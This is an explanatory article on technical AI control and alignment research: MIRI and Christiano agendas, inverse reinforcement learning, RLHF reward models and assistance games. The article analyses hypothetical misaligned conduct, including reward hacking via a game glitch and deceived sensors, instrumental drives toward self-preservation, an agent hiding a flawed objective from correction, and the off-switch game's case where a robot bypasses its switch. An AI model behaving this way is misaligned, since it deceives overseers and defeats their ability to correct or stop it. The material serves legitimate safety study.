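# Technical research agendas for controlling advanced AI

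## The control problem and the programmes proposed for it

Between 2014 and 2016, several groups of researchers wrote plans for keeping AI systems under human control as the systems grew more capable. They called their subject the control problem, or AI control, and used the term broadly. In *Scalable AI control*, a December 2015 essay on Arbital (a website for explanations of mathematics and AI), the researcher Paul Christiano described it as "getting AI systems to do what we want them to do". Another researcher, Daniel Dewey, used the term just as broadly to cover the risks that arise when a system far more capable than people pursues a task against their interests, in an essay that Conn (2015) excerpted in *The Superintelligence Control Problem*.

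The phrase has since acquired a second meaning. Research under that name now often starts with a model that its operators do not trust, and tries to get useful work from it while limiting the harm it could do. *AI Control*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this with alignment, the attempt to build agents that do not misbehave. The researchers of 2014 to 2016 mostly worked on what CSET would call alignment.

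### An agent playing a game

A program that plays a platform game is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings (here the screen) and chooses actions (left, right, jump). Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The programmer adds a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, such as 1 for every coin and 10 for reaching the end of the level. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The program begins by pressing buttons more or less at random, and the training procedure makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The aim is to increase the total reward over a game, usually with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1.

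Chance enters when the program reaches a pit. Suppose that a jump clears the pit four times in five and leads to the 10 points at the end, that a fall ends the game with nothing, and that a safe side path yields 6 coins and no finish. Leaving the discount aside, the jump is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average and the path 6, so a program that maximises expected reward jumps. Decision theorists describe an idealised rational agent in the same way, but with a *utility function*, a numerical ranking of outcomes, in place of the reward. The *expected utility* of an action a is the utility U(o) of each possible outcome o, weighted by the probability of that outcome given the action:

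EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The idealised agent takes the action for which this sum is largest.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues distinguish reward from utility functions. Reward is a signal that reaches the agent through its inputs, while a utility function ranks states of the world as the agent models them. Their example is an agent that should put a sandwich in a room. If its reward comes from a camera, a scale and a person pressing a button, then a printed photograph, a rock of the right weight and a deceived person will produce as much reward as a real sandwich. An agent whose utility function referred to actual sandwiches would gain nothing from this deception, but how to write or train such a function was an open problem.

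### Two difficulties

Suppose the game also has a bug that makes one wall release a coin each time the player bumps into it. At one bump a second, a five-minute game brings 300 points, far more than playing as intended. A clumsy learner never finds the wall, but a better one does and then stops finishing levels. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, earning high reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. Taylor and colleagues use a similar glitch to point out that a more capable system can be worse at what people care about.

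Taylor and colleagues trace the problem to two obstacles that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had named in 2014. One is that objectives are hard to specify, because human values are "(at best) very difficult to pin down". Russell also gave a reason why an almost correct objective may not be good enough. If the world has n variables and the objective mentions only k of them, an optimiser will give up any amount of the others for the smallest gain in those k. It will therefore often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of them. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that plans the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. It might rent computers, or it might multiply robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and the instruction "find a cure" does not rule out the second plan.

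In practice, search processes sometimes find solutions their designers did not foresee. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes how Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by mutation and selection) to evolve an oscillator. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have produced this solution.

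Russell's other obstacle is that a sufficiently capable system will favour its own survival and the acquisition of resources, whatever its task. This is an *instrumental incentive*, a reason to want something because it serves almost any goal. Steve Omohundro had made the argument in 2008. An agent can better achieve most objectives if nobody destroys it or redirects it to a different objective, and if it uses resources more efficiently, acquires more of them and improves its own thinking. The argument does not require a survival instinct or a lust for power. Soares and Fallenstein expect neither in a machine, though they add that a machine would not acquire fairness or compassion by default either.

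The two difficulties make each other worse. Operators who find that they have misstated an objective will want to correct it. An agent that pursues the flawed objective and understands this has a reason to hide the flaw, because after the correction it would no longer pursue that objective.

This is an argument about what follows from pursuing a long-range objective very well, not an observation of any system that existed in 2016. Its force depends on whether people build agents that pursue such objectives. Christiano guessed in 2015 that the problem would probably take care of itself, because by the time people could build very capable systems, they would also be good at building ones that do what they want. Christiano studied the unfavourable cases in case that guess was wrong, much as a car engineer thinks about crashes.

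### The agendas of 2014 to 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published its agenda in December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists six supporting papers and notes that MIRI later renamed the agenda *Agent Foundations*, the name people now use. Soares and Fallenstein divide the work into three parts. Highly reliable agent design is about building an agent that dependably pursues whatever goals it has. Error tolerance is about making the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes, and value specification is about giving it goals worth pursuing.

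Four of the agenda's six topics belong to reliable design. Soares and Fallenstein defend this choice with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution in terms of game trees and backtracking. No computer can build the full tree, but without the idea it would be hard to say why a practical chess program ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein want the equivalent for general intelligence before anyone builds it. They admit that some readers see generic AI theory here and little that is specific to safety. Christiano reported a more basic objection. Most of the researchers he knew who rejected the agenda found its long-term picture of AI implausible, and success on its problems would not have changed their minds.

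AI researchers had long taken the utility function as given and worked on maximising it. In a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine, Russell objected that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". Russell argued that machines should learn what people value, largely by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee learns something about how much the owner values coffee, but does not come to want coffee itself. Russell conceded that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and proposed giving the machine very broad initial uncertainty about human values and an aversion to risk, so that it would question people at length before doing anything serious. In August 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, gave Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell's direction.

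Christiano favoured methods that researchers could try on existing machine learning systems and that would keep working as those systems improved, and called such methods scalable. Christiano described this approach in Arbital's *Research directions in AI control*, written with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. One example of a method that does not scale is a reinforcement learner that plans parties, whose user presses a button to reward good plans. Once the learner plans better than the user can judge, it is rewarded for plans that merely look good. Yet if its income depended on the party's profits, the same learner would apply its full ability to making money. For Christiano, the control problem is this gap between how well AI systems can serve human values and how well they can serve other values.

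Taylor and colleagues, also at MIRI, produced a second agenda in 2016 that stays closer to machine learning and has eight topics. Two of these, human imitation and informed oversight (training a system to act in ways an overseer can assess), draw heavily on Christiano's work. A third, averting instrumental incentives, includes the shutdown problem. A fourth is how to give a system goals that refer to the world rather than to its sensors. The other four are ways to make a flawed objective less dangerous.

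*Ambiguity identification* starts from a parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. Every Soviet tank in the photographs stood in sunshine and every American one under cloud, and the network had learned to measure brightness. A "Knows What It Knows" learner would keep both the tank hypothesis and the brightness hypothesis, since both fit the data, and answer only where they agree. It would refer a photograph of an American tank in sunshine to a person. Efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantees hold only if the set contains a correct hypothesis.

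*Conservative concepts* are meant to stop a machine that has studied 10,000 screwdrivers from making a tiny one because it is cheap to make and still passes the machine's test. An *impact measure* penalises side effects, for instance by comparing the predicted state of the world if the agent carries out its plan with the predicted state if it does nothing. This comparison also penalises effects that people want, so an agent that builds a house could lower its penalty by keeping the owner from moving in.

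*Mild optimisation* means pursuing a goal without trying too hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested agents that stop at "good enough", but he also saw the flaw in this idea. An agent asked for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent confidence might first consider making as many as physics allows, and that plan would meet the goal. Taylor's own proposal, the quantilizer, starts with a distribution over fairly ordinary actions, ranks them by their chance of success and picks at random from the top 1 per cent. This makes no action more than a hundred times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution, so expected harm of any kind can grow at most a hundredfold. The difficulty is finding a distribution that is safe enough to sample from and still has a solution in its top 1 per cent.

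These plans were never clearly separate. The Future of Life Institute's map of the field, *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (January 2017), merges both MIRI agendas with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a more empirical list that Dario Amodei, Christiano and others published in 2016. It classifies inverse reinforcement learning as a form of human imitation, though Russell might have classified it differently.

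### Goals or acts

The programmes differ most over the kind of agent to build. Roughly, a goal-directed agent has a measure of how good outcomes are and takes whatever action it expects to lead to the best ones, however distant. The definition is rough because almost any behaviour maximises something. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter A.

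An *act-based agent* takes its guidance from people's views of its next action. Christiano introduced the term in an essay on Arbital to cover agents that do what the user would most approve of, would tell them to do, or would prefer in the short term. Someone watching a machine play chess, for example, may have a preference about the move (castle now), its consequences (keep the bishop), the game, or what a win would bring, such as respect for their research team. Act-based agents follow the shorter-term preferences in this range, as the person would hold them after reflection. The note *Act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* illustrates this with the chess program AlphaZero. It compares the move the program's network proposes at once with the move the program would choose after a very long search, which corresponds to a preference on reflection.

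Christiano argues that approval-directed agents tolerate error. Even a crude model of people will predict that the user does not approve of being killed. An agent whose model is somewhat wrong will still tend to ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which gives people the chance to correct its remaining errors. However, such an agent has only as much foresight as its user, so the user has to keep up with it, probably with the help of other AI systems.

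Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI doubted that the approach would tolerate small errors. He argued that a machine predicting people's approval might generalise that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, fill in a slightly wrong notion of utility, and conclude that they would approve of something fatal. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that the question is whether a machine would notice the mistake as easily as a person does. Ryan Carey raised a more serious objection in a comment. Small errors may be harmless if the agent chooses among things people ordinarily do, but an agent that searches every possible action for the highest predicted approval can choose one for which the prediction is most wrong. Giving up the long-term goal therefore weakens the incentive to gather resources, but the first difficulty remains in the model of what people approve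 of.

Every programme that trains a system must also choose a training objective that would be good to pursue, which later writers call outer alignment, and end up with a system that has really adopted it, which they call inner alignment. The army in the parable chose its objective well enough, but the network learned a different rule that scored equally well on the training pictures. Intelligence alone does not ensure that a system adopts the objective it was trained on. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people understand that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to reproduction, yet they still use contraceptives.

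### What people supply

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers a reward function that would explain a record of people's behaviour. In an assistance game, the machine acts alongside a person and serves that person's reward function while uncertain what it is. An imitation agent receives demonstrations and does what the demonstrator would do in its place. An approval-directed agent learns from an overseer's ratings and takes the action it predicts the overseer would rate highest on reflection. Amplification and debate are meant for large questions that overseers cannot judge alone. The overseers judge smaller questions, and machines combine those judgments in amplification or contest them in debate to answer the large one. Designers of a corrigible agent provide a way to stop or correct it, and give it incentives neither to resist that instruction nor to provoke it. Work on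 reflective agents needs people to supply mathematical standards of sound reasoning that a machine can apply to itself and its successors. In interpretability, people study the trained machine using their own tools and hypotheses.

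## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring what people want from what they do

Writing a reward function for a self-driving car by hand would require someone to list everything that matters in driving and weight each item, for instance by deciding how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to run a stop sign. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer these weights from how people drive. An algorithm takes demonstrations, which record the situations drivers met and what they did, and looks for a reward function that would explain this behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning then uses that reward function to train a policy.

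Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring goals from actions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Copying a driver's actions directly would be simpler, but traffic always varies, so it is more useful for a machine to learn the driver's goals, such as avoiding a collision, which apply on every road. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A machine that learns the goal may also become better at the task than the person who demonstrated it.

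### Which rewards fit

Ng and Russell began with a demonstrator who acts perfectly. Suppose there are finitely many states, and label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in each state is a₁. For each action a, a matrix Pₐ lists the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and R lists the reward of each state. The value of a state is the discounted reward that the demonstrator collects from there on. It satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The behaviour is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value:

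(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Suppose a house has a kitchen and a hall, the discount γ is 0.9, and a person always goes to the kitchen and stays there. The kitchen is then worth 10 × R(kitchen) and the hall R(hall) + 9 × R(kitchen), so the condition reduces to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall). We learn only that the kitchen is no worse than the hall, even if the person behaves perfectly. A reward of zero in both rooms also satisfies the condition. Zero reward does so in every environment and for every behaviour, because R = 0 makes the left side zero, meaning that no action is better than any other.

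Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. They capped the size of the rewards, preferred those under which the best action beats the next best by a wide margin, and penalised large rewards so that only a few states would have nonzero reward. They solved for the reward using linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The rules are sensible, but they reflect the designers' judgment rather than evidence from the demonstrations.

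Usually there are too many states to list, and the designers have only a sample of the expert's behaviour. For these cases, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's average speed. Their algorithm starts from a random policy and finds the weights under which the expert outscores it by the most. It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the list of policies the expert has to outscore, and repeats. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the algorithm an important first step but not very practical.

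### Allowing for mistakes

One lapse is enough to upset the optimality condition. If the person in the house ever wandered into the hall, the only rewards left would be those that make the two rooms equally good. Many later methods assume *Boltzmann rationality* instead, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible. For a single choice,

P(a) ∝ exp(β · R(a))

where β measures how careful the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always take the best option. In a sequence of choices, the place of R(a) goes to the total reward expected from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards.

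The *maximum causal entropy* model differs in that the person also allows for their own later mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster, but only if the traveller makes every connection. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who sometimes misses trains may sensibly take the direct one.

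Now suppose that someone picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann model,

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(tea) − R(coffee)]))

so β times the reward gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The data fix this product and nothing more. A gap of 0.1 with β = 10 describes a mild preference and careful choice. A gap of 10 with β = 0.1 describes a strong preference and careless choice. If the gap is −1 and β is −1, the person prefers coffee and systematically picks the drink they like less. Watching a million more cups would only make the 73 per cent more exact.

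Observing other choices helps a little. If the same person picks tea over water 95 per cent of the time, the product of β and the difference in reward is about 3, so tea beats water by roughly three times as much as it beats coffee. This holds only if β is the same for both choices, and people presumably choose a house more carefully than a drink. Adding more choices never determines the sign, because reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

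### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalised this problem. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which converts the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They also assumed that the machine has been given exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

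Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they happen to do and 0 for anything else, and maximises it. In a third, they hate everything they do and always choose the worst option. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few lines of code. A sensible explanation cannot be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function also reproduces the behaviour.

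They conjectured, but could not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because human bias is full of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed explanation, which puts a minus sign on both planner and reward, is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It is about as simple as the true one, at least in any programming language where negation takes little code, and a machine that adopted it would work against the person.

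*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares inferring preferences with choosing between scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will ever change the relative probability of such theories, but this hardly matters, since either will do for making predictions. It matters a great deal with preferences, because the machine will act on the ones it infers.

Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem. An answer is also behaviour, and to rely on it the machine must assume that the person is honest and knows what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*, and see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. They do not conclude that IRL is hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. People must therefore share some assumptions,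 which designers could build into a machine. The theorem shows only that a machine cannot find these assumptions from observation and a preference for simplicity alone.

### What remains open under a correct model

Suppose the designers do assume a model of the person, and the model is right. The reward is still not unique. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

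R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The lecture notes *Inverse RL* credit this *potential shaping* to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). In the house, let Φ be 0 in the hall and 10 in the kitchen. With a discount of 0.9, going from the hall to the kitchen adds 9 points, and every later step in the kitchen subtracts 1. If the agent stays forever, the discounted deductions total 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which cancels the bonus. Over any route, the discounted changes to the reward total −Φ(starting state), so they cannot change which route is best.

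*S′-redistribution* also leaves behaviour unchanged. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying 4 or 6 has an average payout of 5, as does one with equal chances of paying −1,000 or 1,010.

Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann behaviour determines the reward up to these two changes, and that the same is true of maximum causal entropy. Neither change affects how policies rank, so the ambiguity is harmless while the machine stays in the environment where it learned. Perfect behaviour is less informative, because it identifies the best policies but usually not the order of the rest. If someone makes small mistakes more often than large ones, the frequency of each mistake helps us infer how bad it is.

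Things go wrong when the machine uses the reward under different conditions. Suppose it discounts at 0.89 where the person discounted at 0.9. The penalties for staying in the kitchen now add up to about 8.1, and the shaping terms leave a surplus of 0.9 for going there, even if the person did not care which room they were in. With a potential of 10,000 in the kitchen, the surplus would be about 900, enough to outweigh everything the person did care about. The tickets have a similar problem. If the better result becomes 60 per cent likely, the first ticket is worth 5.2 and the second 206.

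Skalse and Abate show that any change in the discount can have this effect if actions make a difference, and so can any change, however small, in how the environment responds to actions. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour perfectly can then be as far apart as possible under STARC, their family of distances between rewards. STARC distances first remove shaping and redistribution, then put both rewards on the same scale. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because doubling every reward changes no decision, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but lead to opposite decisions. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one reward in place of the other gives at most slightly worse results, while a large distance means that the results can be much worse.

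### Wrong models of the person

No simple model of people is quite right, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. A method that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates none. The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β as long as β is constant, because the error only rescales the reward. The mild and the strong preference for tea therefore lead to the same ranking of policies. If the designers only need to identify the best policies, the demonstrator only has to take every action occasionally and the best action most often. A person with a systematic bias may not meet even that condition.

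In any of the standard models, even a slight error in the discount rate or in the assumptions about how the environment works can leave the inferred reward far from the true one. This is a problem because research on human behaviour suggests that people discount hyperbolically, which no constant γ can reproduce. Under hyperbolic discounting, waiting from today until tomorrow bothers people more than waiting one extra day a year from now.

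These results show only that a disastrous reward can fit the data. A particular algorithm may not choose it, and a penalty on large rewards, such as Ng and Russell's, would count against a potential of 10,000. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. How good a model has to be in practice is still unclear.

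Joar Skalse has turned these questions into a research programme, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*. It covers how best to express goals to a machine, how to measure the difference between two goals, which learning methods arrive at a good enough reward, and how to optimise a reward that is probably a little wrong. IRL appeals to Skalse because it can use ordinary behaviour, which is far more plentiful than specially labelled data. But if small errors in the model of the person lead to large errors in the reward, Skalse writes, "we should probably give up on IRL". Skalse thought that, with more researchers, a mathematical theory of outer alignment might take one to three years. The theory would not cover inner alignment, which may be the bigger problem.

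### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge what they cannot demonstrate. Hardly anyone could specify the joint movements of a simulated runner, as The Gradient points out, but anyone can see whether it is running properly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, relies on such judgements. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score, to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry model:

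P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the tea equation with β set to 1. If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that raters will pick A 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

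Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat demonstrations and comparisons as two kinds of evidence about one hidden reward. Each piece of evidence rules out some rewards, and any reward consistent with all the evidence might be the true one. Comparisons also leave ambiguity, because the predicted preferences depend only on differences in score. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot show whether any of the answers is good.

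RLHF also inherits the assumption about mistakes. As *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* notes, it assumes that raters' choices reflect the underlying reward, apart from Boltzmann noise. If raters reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model cannot treat this as an error, so it scores confidence higher and the language model learns to sound confident.

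### Recent work on the ambiguity

Theorists had been trying to compute the whole set of rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that without further assumptions no algorithm can do this efficiently when there are very many states. They propose instead to grade individual rewards by the gap between the most that any policy could earn under a reward and what the demonstrator earns under it. If a driver's route earns 9 and the best route earns 10, the gap is 1. When a limited number of features can describe the environment, the data needed to learn how it works grow with the square of that number, not with the number of states. That makes it feasible to check a proposed reward in a large environment, though a reward of zero everywhere still gets a perfect grade.

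Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and optimise it as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option whose worst loss, over all the rewards that fit, is smallest. For example, suppose a robot has to fetch a drink and two rewards fit equally well. One gives tea 10 points and coffee 0, the other reverses them, and both give water 6. Tea or coffee could turn out 10 points worse than the best drink, while water is at most 4 points worse, so the robot brings water. Sometimes even the safest option has a bad worst case, and the designers then need more feedback. If they allowed every planner that Armstrong and Mindermann consider, this would certainly happen, because no reward could be ruled out. So far the algorithm covers only a narrower task, estimating how much better one policy is than another.

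IRL can also use an AI system as the demonstrator. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used RLHF to make language models less toxic, then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. They paired each trained model's text with text from the original model, treated the trained model's version as preferred, and fitted a reward that gave extra weight to pairs it got wrong or nearly tied. The recovered reward was closer to the known training signal than the one standard IRL produced, and retraining models on it reduced toxicity almost as much as training on the real signal. Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. They could check the recovered reward against the training signal because they had chosen that signal, but an outside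 auditor of a commercial model could not.

Knowing an AI system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned their effects. It must then treat patients who are also taking a drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two models of the body fit everything the AI has seen. In one, the first treatment works for 20 per cent of these patients and the second for 80 per cent. In the other, the first works for 80 per cent and the second for 40 per cent. An observer who does not know which model the AI has learned therefore cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

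*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning the reward separately from any policy, so that people can inspect, correct and reuse it. The reward scores a situation by how well it matches data from experts. This comes close to one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations, in which people want whatever they do, and the score would reward the experts' habitual errors too. The proposal includes human reviewers to find and repair such faults, and much would depend on them.

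### Whether there is one reward to find

All these methods assume that a person's values fit into a single reward function. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses this argument against IRL and RLHF. If Berlin was right, some pairs of outcomes have no correct ranking, but a learned utility function ranks them anyway. Spizzirri's example is content moderation, where free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy conflict, and any fixed set of weights sacrifices something important.

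The worry also has a more technical form that does not depend on Berlin. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work in which they found natural preferences that cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward function, where the reward for a step depends only on that step. Skalse's agenda lists alternatives, including rewards that depend on the past and systems with several separate objectives.

Using several objectives is also the usual reply to Spizzirri. The machine discards only those options that another option beats on some objective and at least matches on the rest, and does not rank what is left. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement, but points out that the machine still needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision in order to act. That seems right, though it applies to people too. A human moderator who has to keep or delete a post also decides without a common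 measure, and nobody infers that the moderator has no values. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea that there is one correct function to discover than against using a learned function for a limited job. Spizzirri similarly considers fixed specifications often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside.

Spizzirri objects to relying on human decisions because people cannot rule on every case. They might not have to if the machine asked only when the answer would change what it does. To do this, the machine would need to track its uncertainty about the reward and treat the person as a partner in the task, not just someone to watch.

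## Assistance games: a machine that is unsure of its goal

An owner who wanted a household robot to take over making the coffee would not just make it as efficiently as possible while the robot watched. They would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL leaves no room for this, because it assumes that people behave as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the person and the robot two players in one game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and the more general name is *assistance game*. The game consists of

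M = ⟨S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible goals, and only the human knows the real goal, θ. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). P₀ is the probability distribution over the first state and θ, and γ is the discount factor. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward, where the human's policy may depend on θ and the robot's only on what it has observed.

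The robot's reward depends on θ, which it does not know, so information about θ helps it get a higher reward. If a short question would reveal which of two plans the owner prefers, asking raises the expected reward. If the owner undoes something the robot did, that is evidence about θ, and the best policy takes it into account. Designers do not have to add a separate reward for asking questions or accepting corrections.

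An example from the same paper shows why the human has a reason to teach. A person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items, and then the robot, working alone, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples, without learning how slight the preference is, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. An expert demonstration in the IRL sense is therefore not always the best one, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to depart from it. In their simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid, the expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A demonstrator trying to teach visited both good areas, and the robot did better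 afterwards.

Games in which two players hold private information are generally extremely hard to solve. Here the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could turn the game into a problem for a single decision-maker, in which the robot's current probabilities for θ are all it needs to remember about the past. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The solution still assumes that both players follow their optimal policies, but designers cannot program the human to do so.

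### The off-switch game

Rohin Shah of the Center for Human-Compatible AI describes two routes to a helpful system in his slides *AGI Safety Research Agendas*. The system can learn preferences and become corrigible as a result, or it can be corrigible and learn preferences as a result. Assistance games take the first route, and the main argument that it could work comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the four researchers who introduced CIRL.

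In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as a random draw of the action's value, made before play and revealed only to the human.

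Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The robot leaves its off switch alone because this human would use it only to stop a bad action. It would have no such reason to tolerate a switch that lightning might trip at random.

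Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief about the action's value U. With a rational human, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. In the example it is min(6, 8) = 6. If the robot is 95 per cent sure the action is good, the value falls to min(9.5, 1) = 1, so the robot still defers, but by a much smaller margin.

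The theorem assumes that the human knows what the action is worth to them and always chooses accordingly, and that the robot is maximising the human's utility and has sound probabilities. It also assumes that waiting does not reduce utility, that there is only one decision, and that the robot has no other way to learn about U. Dropping any one of these assumptions can change the result. For example, if a delay reduced utility by 1.5 points, the robot that is 95 per cent sure would act without asking.

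Now let the human make the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time.

| Robot's confidence | Human's errors | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | none | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

In the last row, the human would wrongly stop a good action in 19 per cent of cases, losing 1.9 points on average, and wrongly allow a bad one in 1 per cent, losing another 0.2. The total loss of 2.1 points is more than the 1 point that a perfect human would add, so the robot bypasses the switch. With these payoffs, it bypasses the switch whenever the human's error rate exceeds about 9.5 per cent.

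Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general version of this trade-off. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and its slope π′ measures how well the human's decisions track that worth. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The case for deference is stronger when the robot is more uncertain and the human's decisions are more reliable. We sometimes want a robot not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

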